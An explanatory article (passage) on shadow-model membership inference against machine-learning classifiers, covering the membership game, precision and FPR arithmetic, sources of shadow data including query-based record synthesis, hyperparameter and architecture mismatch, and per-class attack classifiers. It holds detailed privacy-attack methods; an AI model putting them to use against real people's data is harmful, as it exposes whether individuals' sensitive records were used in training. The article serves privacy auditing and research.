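# Shadow-model membership inference: how the attack classifiers are trained and what the method costs

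## What membership inference tests and why it needs shadow models

Membership inference is the task of working out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker has the record and can query the trained model, but has no list of the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend doses of a drug, using records of patients who all have one disease, and lets outsiders query it. Someone with a copy of a patient's clinical record could try to find out whether that record was in the training data. If it was, the patient has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced shadow models, gives an example of this kind. Later work usually dates the paper to 2017, when it was published. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a close variant, a medical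 study of people with a rare disease.

The example holds only if the training records have something sensitive in common and the inference is close to certain, since a patient can plausibly deny an accusation that is often wrong. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed the best-known attacks on classifiers and concluded that they are a weak threat under realistic conditions. They also warn developers against using the attacks as their main measure of privacy, because overestimating the risk can lead developers to adopt defences that reduce accuracy for little benefit.

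Most people who run membership inference tests today want to measure how much a model leaks about its training data, not to learn about particular people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) calls membership inference by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. One reason is that worse attacks, which extract whole training records, use it as a component. Researchers also use it to check "unlearning", the removal of a record's influence from a trained model, as *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) notes.

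Companies and public bodies have built membership inference into their tools. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's auditing software, which includes attacks that use shadow models. In Britain, publicly funded researchers wrote SACRO-ML, a package that simulates attacks on a model before it leaves a secure environment where sensitive data such as health records are kept. The sample code on the package's page in PyPI, the public index of Python software, sets the number of shadow models to 100. Membership inference also matters to European regulators, because EU data protection law covers only personal data and a developer may therefore want to claim that a model is anonymous. Slides from the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, list resistance to membership inference among the factors an authority can consider when assessing such a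 claim.

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, which model inversion cannot determine. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer features of a hidden input or to construct a typical example of a class, and it generally produces something like an average of the class.

### Classifiers, prediction vectors and overfitting

The original method attacks classifiers, which developers build by supervised training on labeled records. In the hospital's case, each record is a list of facts about a patient, and the label is the right dose (low, medium or high). A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its error on these records small. The developer hopes the resulting rule will also work for patients outside the training data.

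For each record, the classifier returns a prediction vector, a list with one probability per class, adding up to 1. The hospital's model might return 0.03 for low, 0.95 for medium and 0.02 for high. The predicted label is medium, the class with the highest probability. Membership inference uses the whole vector, not just the label, because the probabilities show how confident the prediction was.

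That confidence can depend on whether the record was in the training data. Training reduces error on the training records, so a model can fit their accidental details along with the general pattern. This is called overfitting, and the usual measure is the train-test gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. In a demonstration by Melis and colleagues, an image classifier labelled 96.87% of its training images correctly but only 84.77% of new ones, a gap of about 12 percentage points. An overfitted hospital model might give the correct dose a probability of 0.95 for a patient in its training data and 0.70 for a very similar patient who was not.

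Overfitting only partly explains why models leak information about their training data. Shokri and colleagues found that a model's type and structure also affect how much it leaks, so a less overfitted model can leak more than a more overfitted one built differently. The train-test gap is also an average, so a model with a small gap may still behave very differently on a few unusual training records than on new ones.

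In the standard setting, the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the parameters. An attacker with white-box access has the parameters and can inspect the computations inside the model. Customers of Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, the commercial services that Shokri and colleagues attacked, normally had black-box access. A customer uploaded a dataset, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could then query the model through an interface (an API) but not download it. Google did not even disclose the type of model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) explains that black-box access varies in how much it reveals, since some models return the whole prediction vector and others only the predicted label.

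### The membership game

Researchers formally define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the target model, and an adversary, who guesses whether a given example was in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues use the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, making sure that it is not in the training set (a non-member).
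3. The challenger gives the adversary the record and its correct label, but keeps the result of the coin flip secret.
4. The adversary may query the target model and may draw more records from the population. The adversary then answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The adversary wins if the answer matches the coin.

Random guessing is right half the time, so only a higher success rate is evidence of leakage. Members and non-members must come from the same population. If the members were all patients from 2015 and the non-members all patients from 2020, an adversary could tell them apart by the dates without querying the model.

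Step 4 assumes that the adversary gets extra records from the population, which for the hospital's model means records of similar patients. An outsider may not be able to obtain these, and the shadow-model method needs either them or a substitute.

Evaluators usually reuse the same target model for multiple rounds. Shokri and colleagues trained a target, then tested the attack on equal numbers of records from the target's training set and a separate test set, so a blind guess had a one-half chance of being correct.

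### Counting right and wrong answers

Imagine that an auditor tests an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members and gets these results.

| | Attack answers "member" | Attack answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 60 | 40 |
| 100 non-members | 20 | 80 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of members that the attack labels as members, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, here 20%. Precision is the share of records labeled as members that are in fact members. The attack labeled 80 records as members and 60 of those labels were correct, so its precision is 75%.

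Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when half the records are members. The attack correctly classified 60 of 100 members and 80 of 100 non-members, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. Guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues object to balanced accuracy as a measure of privacy, partly because it treats labeling a non-member as a member and missing a member as equally bad.

Precision has a peculiarity that matters for anyone reading an audit: it depends on how common members are among the records tested. If p is the proportion of members, then

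precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

In the table, p is one half. If the auditor runs the same attack on a group in which only one record in ten is a member, the TPR and FPR stay at 60% and 20%, but precision falls from 75% to 25%, so three out of four accusations are false. Jebreel and colleagues use this formula with p at 10% and count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95%. An attack with a TPR of 60% would need an FPR of about 0.35% or lower to meet that threshold.

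Most attacks compute a score for each record and label the record a member when the score exceeds a threshold, so all these figures also depend on the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the attack in the table might identify only 10 members but mislabel only one non-member. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. Ties aside, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 1 means that every member scores higher than every non-member, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

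### From pooled DNA to trained models

The question is older than its application to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, asked whether a known person's DNA was present in a mixture of many people's. They looked at several hundred thousand positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position they took the frequency of one genetic variant in the person (Y, which is 0, 0.5 or 1), in the mixture (M) and in a reference population of similar ancestry (Pop), and computed

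D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|.

D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. For example, if a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population and a person carries two copies of it, Y is 1. Adding that person to 99 others whose average is 0.5 moves the mixture's frequency to 0.505, so D is 0.005. A single shift of this size is too small to distinguish from noise, but a t-test on the average of D detects a consistent tendency over hundreds of thousands of positions. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the method identified every contributor, including people who had supplied as little as about 0.1% of the DNA, with no false positives. Genetic studies had been publishing pooled frequencies partly to hide who took part, and Homer and colleagues showed that pooling did not hide it.

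Later work on such statistics used the name "tracing attacks". Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as essentially the same, with a major difference in what the attacker sees. Homer's method starts from published frequencies, which have a simple, known relation to each person's data, while Shokri and colleagues had only the outputs of a model of unknown structure, which they queried through an API.

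### The missing labels

Homer's method also had a baseline, since the reference population showed roughly what the frequencies would be without the person. A prediction vector doesn't come with one. If the hospital's model gives a patient's correct dose a probability of 0.95, the patient may have been in the training data, or the case may be so easy that any competent model would be just as confident.

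An attacker could try to learn the difference from examples by training a second classifier, the attack classifier (Shokri and colleagues call it the attack model), that takes a prediction vector and outputs "in" or "out". This supervised training needs labeled examples. The attacker can collect prediction vectors from the target for as long as the API permits, but can't tell which belong to members because the owner has not published the training set. Records that the attacker gathered independently may be safe to treat as non-members, but they supply only "out" examples, and the classifier needs both.

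Shokri and colleagues got the labels from shadow models, which are meant to behave like the target and which the attacker trains on data the attacker chooses. (Some later papers call them reference models.) The attacker knows which records went into training each shadow model and can therefore label every output correctly. The attacker trains the attack classifier on these labelled outputs, then applies it to the target's output on the record in question.

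The attack assumes that similar models, trained in a similar way on similar data, leak membership in similar ways. Shokri and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. If it fails, for instance because the shadow models overfit much more than the target, the attack classifier will associate membership with the wrong level of confidence.

An auditor who works for the model's owner has the true membership labels, because the owner knows what was in the training set. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) separates an "Audit Mode", with full access to these labels, from an "Attack Mode". Shadow models are still useful to this auditor. To find out what an outsider could infer, the auditor has to run the attack with only an outsider's information and use the true labels only to score the results. The target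 model was also trained either with or without a given record, so it cannot show on its own how its output on that record would have differed in the other case. Making that comparison requires training more models, some with the record and some without it.

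## Building the shadow models and finding data for them

Before training a shadow model, the attacker has to choose a type of model and find records to train it on. Shokri and colleagues proposed several ways of doing each, and later researchers measured what happens when the attacker guesses wrong.

### Choosing the type of model

An attacker who knows the target's training algorithm and structure can reuse them for the shadow models. For example, one target in the 2017 experiments was a neural network for shopping records, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, a learning rate of 0.001 and up to 200 passes over the training data. A shadow model for this target would have the same layer and the same hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer fixes before training starts.

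A customer of a cloud service doesn't know these details. Shokri and colleagues got around this by uploading the shadow models' training data to the service that had trained the target. Google Prediction API gave customers no settings to change, so an attacker could expect it to train the shadow models the same way it had trained the target. Amazon ML let customers change a few settings, including the number of passes over the data and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting). An attacker using Amazon ML therefore had to know or guess the settings the target's owner had chosen.

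This approach works only while the service still trains models as it did when it trained the target. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google deprecated its Prediction API in April 2018. Researchers can no longer repeat the Google experiments on the original service.

### How many records the attacker needs

Each shadow model needs a training set, which supplies the "in" examples, and a held-out set of the same size, which supplies the "out" examples. In the 2017 experiments, the shadow training sets were as large as the target's, for instance 10,000 shopping records. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* that a real outsider may not know the size of the target's training set.

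The same record can be used for more than one shadow model. spring-epfl's *mia*, an open-source library (no longer maintained) that implements the 2017 attack, draws a new random sample of the attacker's records for each shadow model, trains the model on half of the sample and holds out the other half. An attacker with 20,000 shopping records could therefore train any number of shadow models on 10,000 records each by splitting the same 20,000 differently every time.

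Sharing records with the target is a different matter, because an outsider is unlikely to have the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues state three rules for their experiments:

- Each model's training set and test set have the same size and no records in common.
- The target's datasets and the shadow models' datasets have no records in common.
- Different shadow models' datasets may overlap.

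If the training set has n records, the target model uses 2n and the shadow models use at least another 2n, so the dataset must contain at least 4n records. The table compares this minimum with the datasets' actual sizes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small color photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Records in the dataset | Largest training set (n) | Minimum needed (4n) |
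|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 197,324 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Texas hospital stays | 67,330 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Locations | 5,010 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 29,540 | 118,160 |

The largest CIFAR-100 experiment cannot have followed the rules, because the target's training and test sets would have taken 59,080 of the 60,000 images and left 920 for the shadow models. The second-largest, with 19,920 training images, cannot have followed them either, because it would have needed 79,680 images. CIFAR-10 has exactly enough images. The location dataset has enough records only if the training set had 1,200, the figure in the paper's description of the setup. The paper's description of the data gives 1,600, which would require 6,400 records.

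Elsewhere the paper states a weaker condition, that the shadow models' training sets don't overlap with the target's. The largest CIFAR-100 experiment could meet this condition only if at least 28,620 of the 29,540 images held out for each shadow model came from the target's training set, which an outsider wouldn't have. Otherwise, the shadow models trained on some of the target's training images, which Shokri and colleagues say would make the attack perform better. Either way, the attacker in the two largest CIFAR-100 experiments has more data than the rules allow.

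The effect on the results may be small. The two smaller CIFAR-100 experiments do fit the rules, and their precision was just as high. Carlini and colleagues also tested overlap directly with their later attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). It uses shadow models to estimate what outputs to expect for each record. They added about 210,000 ImageNet images to CIFAR-10 and trained a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 images each. LiRA did equally well whether or not the shadow models' data could include the target's training images.

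An auditor who controls the data can avoid the problem by splitting it as Salem and colleagues did. They cut each dataset into four equal parts: one to train the target, one to serve as its non-members, one to train the shadow model and one to hold out from the shadow model. The target then trains on only a quarter of the data, so it probably overfits more than a model trained on all of it. Their CIFAR-100 target had a train-test gap of 78 percentage points.

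### Real, noisy and statistical data

The most obvious source of shadow data is real records from the same population as the target's training data, but which the target did not train on. For the hospital's model, these could be records of patients with the same disease at another hospital.

The attacker may only have records that contain errors or come from a slightly different population. Shokri and colleagues simulated this with the profiles of Foursquare users in Bangkok, each with 446 yes-or-no features recording whether the user had visited a particular area or type of place. They randomly altered 10% or 20% of the features in the shadow models' data and attacked a model that Google had trained on unaltered profiles. Precision was 0.678 with clean shadow data, 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%, and recall was at least 0.98 each time. Guessing would have had a precision of 0.5,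 so 10% noise had little effect, but 20% removed more than a third of the attack's advantage over guessing.

The noise may have been milder than these percentages suggest. The paper describes it in one place as flipping the chosen features and in another as replacing them with random values. A random value leaves a yes-or-no feature unchanged half the time, so under the second description "20% noise" would change only about 10% of the features.

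Truex and colleagues also found that adding noise to the shadow data slightly reduced the accuracy of their attacks on logistic regression models for CIFAR-10 and made little difference for three sets of shopping records. Noise in the record being tested reduced accuracy more. Accuracy kept rising as the shadow dataset grew on CIFAR-10 and one of the shopping datasets, but leveled off at about 700 records on another. They advise attackers with limited resources to collect more shadow records rather than cleaner ones.

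An attacker with no individual records may still have statistics about the population, such as each feature's marginal distribution, which is how often each of its values occurs. Shokri and colleagues created 187,300 artificial shopping records by sampling each of 600 features, one per product, independently from its marginal distribution. This preserves each product's popularity but loses the connections between products. Suppose 30% of customers buy bread, 10% buy butter, and everyone who buys butter also buys bread. In the real data 10% of customers buy both, but in the artificial data only 3% do. Truex and colleagues suggest preserving any connections the attacker knows, for example from published figures on which diseases occur together.

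Because none of these sources uses the target to create the shadow data, the attacker needs to query the target only once for each record whose membership is in question.

### Synthesizing records by querying the target

An attacker who has neither records nor statistics can use the target model to search for shadow data. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that records the target classifies with high confidence should resemble its training data. Their algorithm finds such records by hill climbing: it makes random changes to a record and keeps those that do not lower the target's confidence. The attacker needs to know only the format of a record. To create a record for a chosen class, the algorithm works as follows.

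1. Give every feature a random value.
2. Query the target with this record and note the probability of the chosen class.
3. Accept the record if this probability is at least as high as it was for the last accepted record. The first record always passes.
4. If an accepted record's probability is above a fixed threshold, and no other class is more likely, keep the record as shadow data with a chance equal to that probability, and stop.
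5. Otherwise, create a new candidate by changing k randomly chosen features of the last accepted record, and go back to step 2.
6. After a set number of rejections in a row, halve k, but never take it below a fixed minimum.

If the algorithm uses up its allowed number of attempts, it gives up without a record.

For the shopping records, k started at 128, and the algorithm halved it after every ten consecutive rejections, to a minimum of 4. The probability threshold was 0.2. For example, if the chosen class consists of people who mostly buy baby products, the first random record might contain about half of the 600 products, and the target might give the class a probability of 0.01. Changing 128 products raises this to 0.03, so the search continues from the new record. Later, most changes of that size lower the probability, so the algorithm switches to smaller ones. Once the probability reaches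 0.24 and no other class scores higher, the algorithm has a 24% chance of keeping the record and stopping.

The 30,000 records that Shokri and colleagues made this way had an average probability of 0.24. That is far above the 0.01 that an even split across 100 classes would give, but it is hardly high confidence. Each record took 156 queries on average, or about 4.7 million in total.

### What each source achieved

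Shokri and colleagues compared three of the sources by attacking the same target, which Google had trained on 10,000 shopping records in 100 classes.

| Source of shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Marginal distributions | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Synthesis by querying the target | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 |

With shadow data drawn from marginal distributions, the attack labeled too many records as members. It still found nearly all the members, but its precision implies that it also mislabeled about a quarter of the non-members, compared with about 7% when the shadow data was real. With synthesized data, the attack mislabeled few non-members but missed almost half of the members. Part of the difference could come from the number of shadow models, since only 8 were trained on synthesized data.

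Precision also varied widely between classes, despite the overall figure of 0.896. For most classes it was close to the precision achieved with real data, but for a few it was below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Each of those classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target was trained on too few examples from these classes to be confident about any record in them, so the search had little increase in confidence to follow and rarely found a representative record. If the hospital prescribed the high dose to only a few patients, an attacker using synthesis would probably fail on those patients.

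High-resolution images are a problem for a different reason. The search has to find confidently classified inputs by changing features at random, and Shokri and colleagues warn that this may be impractical when the inputs are large images and the task is complex. A photograph has so many pixel values that random changes are very unlikely to turn noise into something that looks like a dog. Inputs built from a model's outputs may also look nothing like its training data. When the same researchers ran model inversion on a CIFAR-10 classifier, people could not recognize what the images showed.

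Salem and colleagues say that the synthesis method is efficient only for yes-or-no features, which they confirmed with its inventors. The published algorithm includes a step for other kinds of feature. This restriction would rule out most clinical records, which contain ages, doses and test results.

When the target is a generator of synthetic data, the attacker has a better option, which is to build the shadow models from the artificial records that organizations publish in place of real ones. An attacker on a classifier has no such published dataset. Auditors of these generators have usually assumed that the attacker has real records from a similar population. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption and used the synthetic data alone. Their attacks still succeeded on two real datasets and two generators.

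### Wrong guesses about hyperparameters

The 2017 experiments either copied the target's training procedure or used the same service. Salem and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the target is a neural network but gets its details wrong. On shopping records in 100 classes, their attack had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86 when the shadow model matched the target. When they halved the number of hidden units, the strength of regularization and the batch size (the number of records processed at a time), precision fell to 0.86 and recall to 0.83. When they doubled these values instead, the figures were 0.82 and 0.80. The paper also reports 0.86 for both measures in what appears to be the same matched setup, so the drop from halving may just be variation between runs.

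Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, found a much larger effect with LiRA. Their targets were image classifiers made by fine-tuning a large pretrained network on a small dataset. An attacker who does not know the target's hyperparameters might sensibly choose those that make each shadow model most accurate, assuming the owner did the same. At an FPR of 0.1%, this attacker identified only a quarter as many members as one who knew the true values.

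These findings may differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. Salem and colleagues used precision and recall over all the test records, while Pradhan and colleagues counted only the members that an attack can identify with almost no false positives. Small errors in the shadow models matter more at this strict threshold.

Pradhan and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to choose hyperparameters that make the shadow models behave like the target, even if they are not the most accurate. The attacker first tunes hyperparameters on several shadow datasets to get a list of candidates. For each candidate, the attacker trains at least one shadow model, runs its dataset through both that model and the target, and calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of each model's scores. The score depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With S for the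 shadow model and T for the target, the attacker picks the candidate that has the lowest average value of

½ [(μ_S − μ_T)² / σ_S² + σ_T² / σ_S² − ln(σ_T² / σ_S²) − 1].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves. It equals zero when the means and variances agree and grows as they move apart.

Shadow models chosen this way did about as well as ones trained with the true hyperparameters, so keeping hyperparameters secret gave the target models no real protection. However, the attacker has to train several times as many models. In addition, only the batch size and learning rate were unknown in the main experiments, and the shadow models' data partly overlapped with the target's.

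### Wrong guesses about the algorithm

Using a different type of algorithm from the target's is riskier. When Salem and colleagues attacked a neural network with a shadow model of another type, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), they described the results as "not very promising". They had more success when they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression model on the same shadow data, then trained one attack classifier on the outputs of all three. Against a neural network or logistic regression target, this worked about as well as knowing the right algorithm. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 and recall from 1.0 to 0.93. The approach assumes that the attacker has included the target's algorithm.

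Truex and colleagues argue that the shadow model need not be the same type as the target. They tried four simple model types in every combination of target, shadow model and attack classifier. For five of their seven datasets, the most accurate combination used a shadow model of a different type from the target.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Using the target's type throughout always came within 0.16 percentage points of the best result, and the best of 64 combinations will often beat that choice by luck. The CIFAR-10 results also show that a mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. Against a decision tree, logistic regression shadow models gave an accuracy of 91% with one type of attack classifier and 60% with another, while decision-tree shadow models gave about 90% with all four. Matching the target's type is safer because an outsider can't check the attack's answers against the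 target's true training set, and so has no direct way to find out which mismatched combination works.

### Wrong guesses about architecture and training data

Even when the target and shadow models are both neural networks, they can differ in architecture, the arrangement of their layers. Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34, one of a family of image classifiers named after their number of layers. Using ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models instead of ResNet-34 ones lowered LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% only from 5% to 4%. Choosing the wrong optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters, made almost no difference. Guessing wrong about data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped, shifted or partly masked copies of the images, weakened the attack more than any other mismatch they tested.

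Pradhan and colleagues report a far greater loss from an architecture mismatch. At the same FPR, the TPR of their attacks fell by nearly 93%, probably because their two main architectures had much less in common. One was a ResNet and the other a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The results in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) fit this explanation, since the notable drop there involved MobileNetV2, whose layers widen and then narrow, unlike those of the other three architectures tested. Mismatches also weakened every attack that *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. In that experiment, the shadow models had a different architecture and optimizer from the target and trained on a larger share of the data.

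An attack that fails with mismatched shadow models is poor evidence that the target model is safe, because a better-informed attacker might succeed. An auditor who works for the model's owner can remove most of this doubt by training the shadow models with the owner's code and settings.

Shadow data from the wrong population can also move an attack's metrics in opposite directions. In another version of their ImageNet experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. LiRA's TPR at low FPRs fell, but its AUC was much higher than before, for reasons they could not explain. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the wrong data improved the attack. Salem and colleagues, who measured precision and recall, had some success even with shadow data from an unrelated task.

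Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that even mild differences between the shadow models and the target can also raise the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that the attack labels as members. An outsider has to set the attack's threshold using the shadow models, because those are the only models whose members the outsider knows. A threshold that mislabels one non-member in a thousand on the shadow models may mislabel many more on the target, and the outsider would not notice. An auditor who knows the target's members can measure the difference by setting the threshold on the shadow models and counting false positives on the target.

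## Training the attack classifiers on shadow-model outputs

After training the shadow models, the attacker uses their labeled outputs to train the attack classifiers. Shokri and colleagues train a separate classifier for each class the target model can predict, so a target with 100 classes requires 100 attack classifiers.

### The procedure

1. Query each shadow model with every record in its own training set, and label the outputs "in".
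2. Query the same shadow model with its held-out set, which has the same number of records, and label the outputs "out".
3. For each query, store a row containing the record's true class, the prediction vector and the "in" or "out" label.
4. Combine the rows from all the shadow models and split them by true class.
5. For each class, train a binary classifier that takes a prediction vector and predicts the label.
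6. To test a record, query the target with it once and pass the prediction vector to the classifier for the record's true class.

The rows leave out the record's features, such as a patient's age or test results, so the classifier can learn only how a model's output differs between members and non-members, not which kinds of patient tend to be members. For the last step, the attacker must know the record's true class, which for the hospital's model is the right dose. Salem and colleagues point out that class labels can be hard to obtain in biomedical settings.

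In the shopping experiment, each of the 20 shadow models had 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, for a total of 20 × 20,000 = 400,000 rows. The 100 classes were uneven in size. An even split would have given each attack classifier 4,000 rows, half of them "in", but a class with only 30 records in every 10,000 would supply about 60 rows per shadow model, or about 1,200 in total.

Many of these rows come from the same records. The target model uses 20,000 shopping records, which leaves 177,324 for the shadow models, so they use each one about 2.3 times on average. A record can be "in" for one shadow model and "out" for another.

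Each attack classifier was either a model trained by Google's service or a small neural network. The network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and a softmax output layer that gave probabilities for "in" and "out". With 100 inputs, the network has about 6,600 parameters but trains on only 4,000 rows. The attack classifier can therefore itself overfit.

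Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) note in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that even a linear classifier can pick out the most vulnerable members. When Truex and colleagues attacked decision trees, the type of attack classifier made little difference if the shadow model was also a decision tree, but it could matter a lot with other types of shadow model.

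Because about half of the training rows are labeled "in", the classifier's probabilities apply to a test set in which about half of the records are members. If only one record in ten is a member, an output of 0.8 from a classifier perfectly calibrated for an even split corresponds to a probability of about 31%. In that case, an auditor who reports the outputs as each person's risk would overstate the risk.

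### A three-class example

The table shows invented outputs from shadow models for the hospital's task. It includes only patients whose correct dose is medium or high; a third classifier would train on the low-dose patients in the same way. Few patients need the high dose, so the models' predictions for them are less confident.

| True class | Low | Medium | High | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | in |
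| Medium | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | in |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.12 | out |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | out |
| High | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.78 | in |
| High | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.74 | in |
| High | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 | out |
| High | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 | out |

Suppose the attack classifiers learn only a threshold on the probability of the true class. The medium-dose classifier could set it at 0.88 and the high-dose classifier at 0.60, and each would label all four of its rows correctly. If the target model gives a patient's correct dose a probability of 0.78, the attack labels the patient "in" when that dose is high and "out" when it is medium.

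No single threshold works for both classes, because a medium-dose non-member scores 0.82 and the high-dose members score only 0.78 and 0.74. The best threshold misclassifies one of the eight rows. Shokri and colleagues split the rows by class to avoid this problem. The typical prediction vector depends heavily on the true class, so pooling the classes would mix that difference up with the effect of membership.

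Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much splitting by class helps attacks that use simple thresholds. Using a separate threshold for each class raised attack accuracy by a modest 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points against models trained on Texas hospital records. Splitting also leaves each classifier with far fewer rows. Some later attacks train one network on all the rows and give it the class as an extra input, while Salem and colleagues use a single classifier whose only inputs are the three largest probabilities.

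### What the classifiers can detect

The simplest signal is the probability of the true class, which training pushes toward 1 for members. Another is how spread out the whole vector is. Shokri and colleagues measure this with normalized entropy. For n classes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The normalized entropy H is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 when it gives every class the same probability. For the vector (0.03, 0.95, 0.02), the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ is −0.232 in natural logarithms, and log 3 is 1.099, so H is 0.21. For the medium-dose non-member with (0.10, 0.65, 0.25), H is 0.78. Shokri and colleagues found that where their attack succeeded, members and non-members had visibly different distributions of both entropy and accuracy.

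Entropy alone has a flaw, which Song and Mittal identified: it ignores the true class. If the right dose is medium, (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) is a confident mistake, yet its entropy is also 0.21. They proposed a modified version, where y is the true class:

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), summing over the other classes.

M is about 0.004 for the correct prediction and 6.2 for the confident mistake.

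Song and Mittal then compared attacks that each use one signal, using a shadow model to set a separate threshold for each class. The table gives the attacks' accuracy on undefended targets. The "correctness" attack labels a record a member whenever the target predicts its class correctly. The results for neural attack classifiers come from earlier papers.

| Target's data | Neural classifier | Correctness | True-class probability | Entropy | Modified entropy |
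|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 100 classes | 67.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Texas hospital stays | 63.0% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Locations | 81.1% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

A threshold on the true-class probability beat the neural classifier on two datasets and nearly matched it on a third. On every dataset except locations, the neural classifiers had the advantage of training on the target's own outputs for some of its members and non-members. A network that receives the whole vector and the true class could have learned the same threshold, so a lower score suggests that it was poorly trained rather than that the extra probabilities were useless. Song and Mittal suspect that settings such as the learning rate and the number of hidden layers were poorly chosen. They recommend running threshold attacks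 alongside neural ones.

The evidence for a third signal, the pattern of wrong classes, is weaker. Shokri and colleagues tested targets that returned only the predicted label, and their attack was still right 66% of the time on shopping records and 73% on Texas hospital records. They attribute this to members and non-members being misclassified into different classes, but correctness alone could account for both figures. The shopping target classified 66% of non-members correctly. If it also classified every member correctly, an attacker could label every correctly classified record a member and be right 67% of the time. The hospital target classified 55% of non-members correctly, so under the same assumption this rule could be right about 73% of the time.

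*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* tested how much of the vector the per-class classifiers need by attacking CIFAR-10 models with only the highest logit, the highest three, or all ten. (Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) The attacks with three and ten logits found similar sets of members, because the remaining values usually add little. The attack with one logit found a less similar set. It could not use the gap between the two highest logits, and the other two attacks tended to find members for which this gap was large.

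The same paper found that rerunning the attack gives different results. It repeated the per-class attack on CIFAR-10 with the same data but different random seeds, which control things like the networks' starting parameters and how the data is split. At an FPR of 10%, each run found many members that the others missed. The paper measured agreement between two runs as the number of members both found, divided by the number at least one found. Agreement averaged below 0.4 across the attacks that involve randomness. Two runs that each found 100 members would score 0.4 if they had about 57 in common.

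Reusing the same shadow models raised agreement by only 8% to 12%, because training the attack classifiers also involves randomness. The paper attributes the per-class attack's especially low agreement to training its shadow models on non-overlapping datasets, which the 2017 procedure does not require. Even so, an auditor should not treat the members found in one run as a complete list of the exposed records.

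### Why the classifiers should work on the target

Using these classifiers on the target assumes that similar models leak membership in similar ways. Truex and colleagues think this assumption is stronger than necessary, because a shadow model only has to show how including a record changes a model's decisions, which it might do without closely copying the target.

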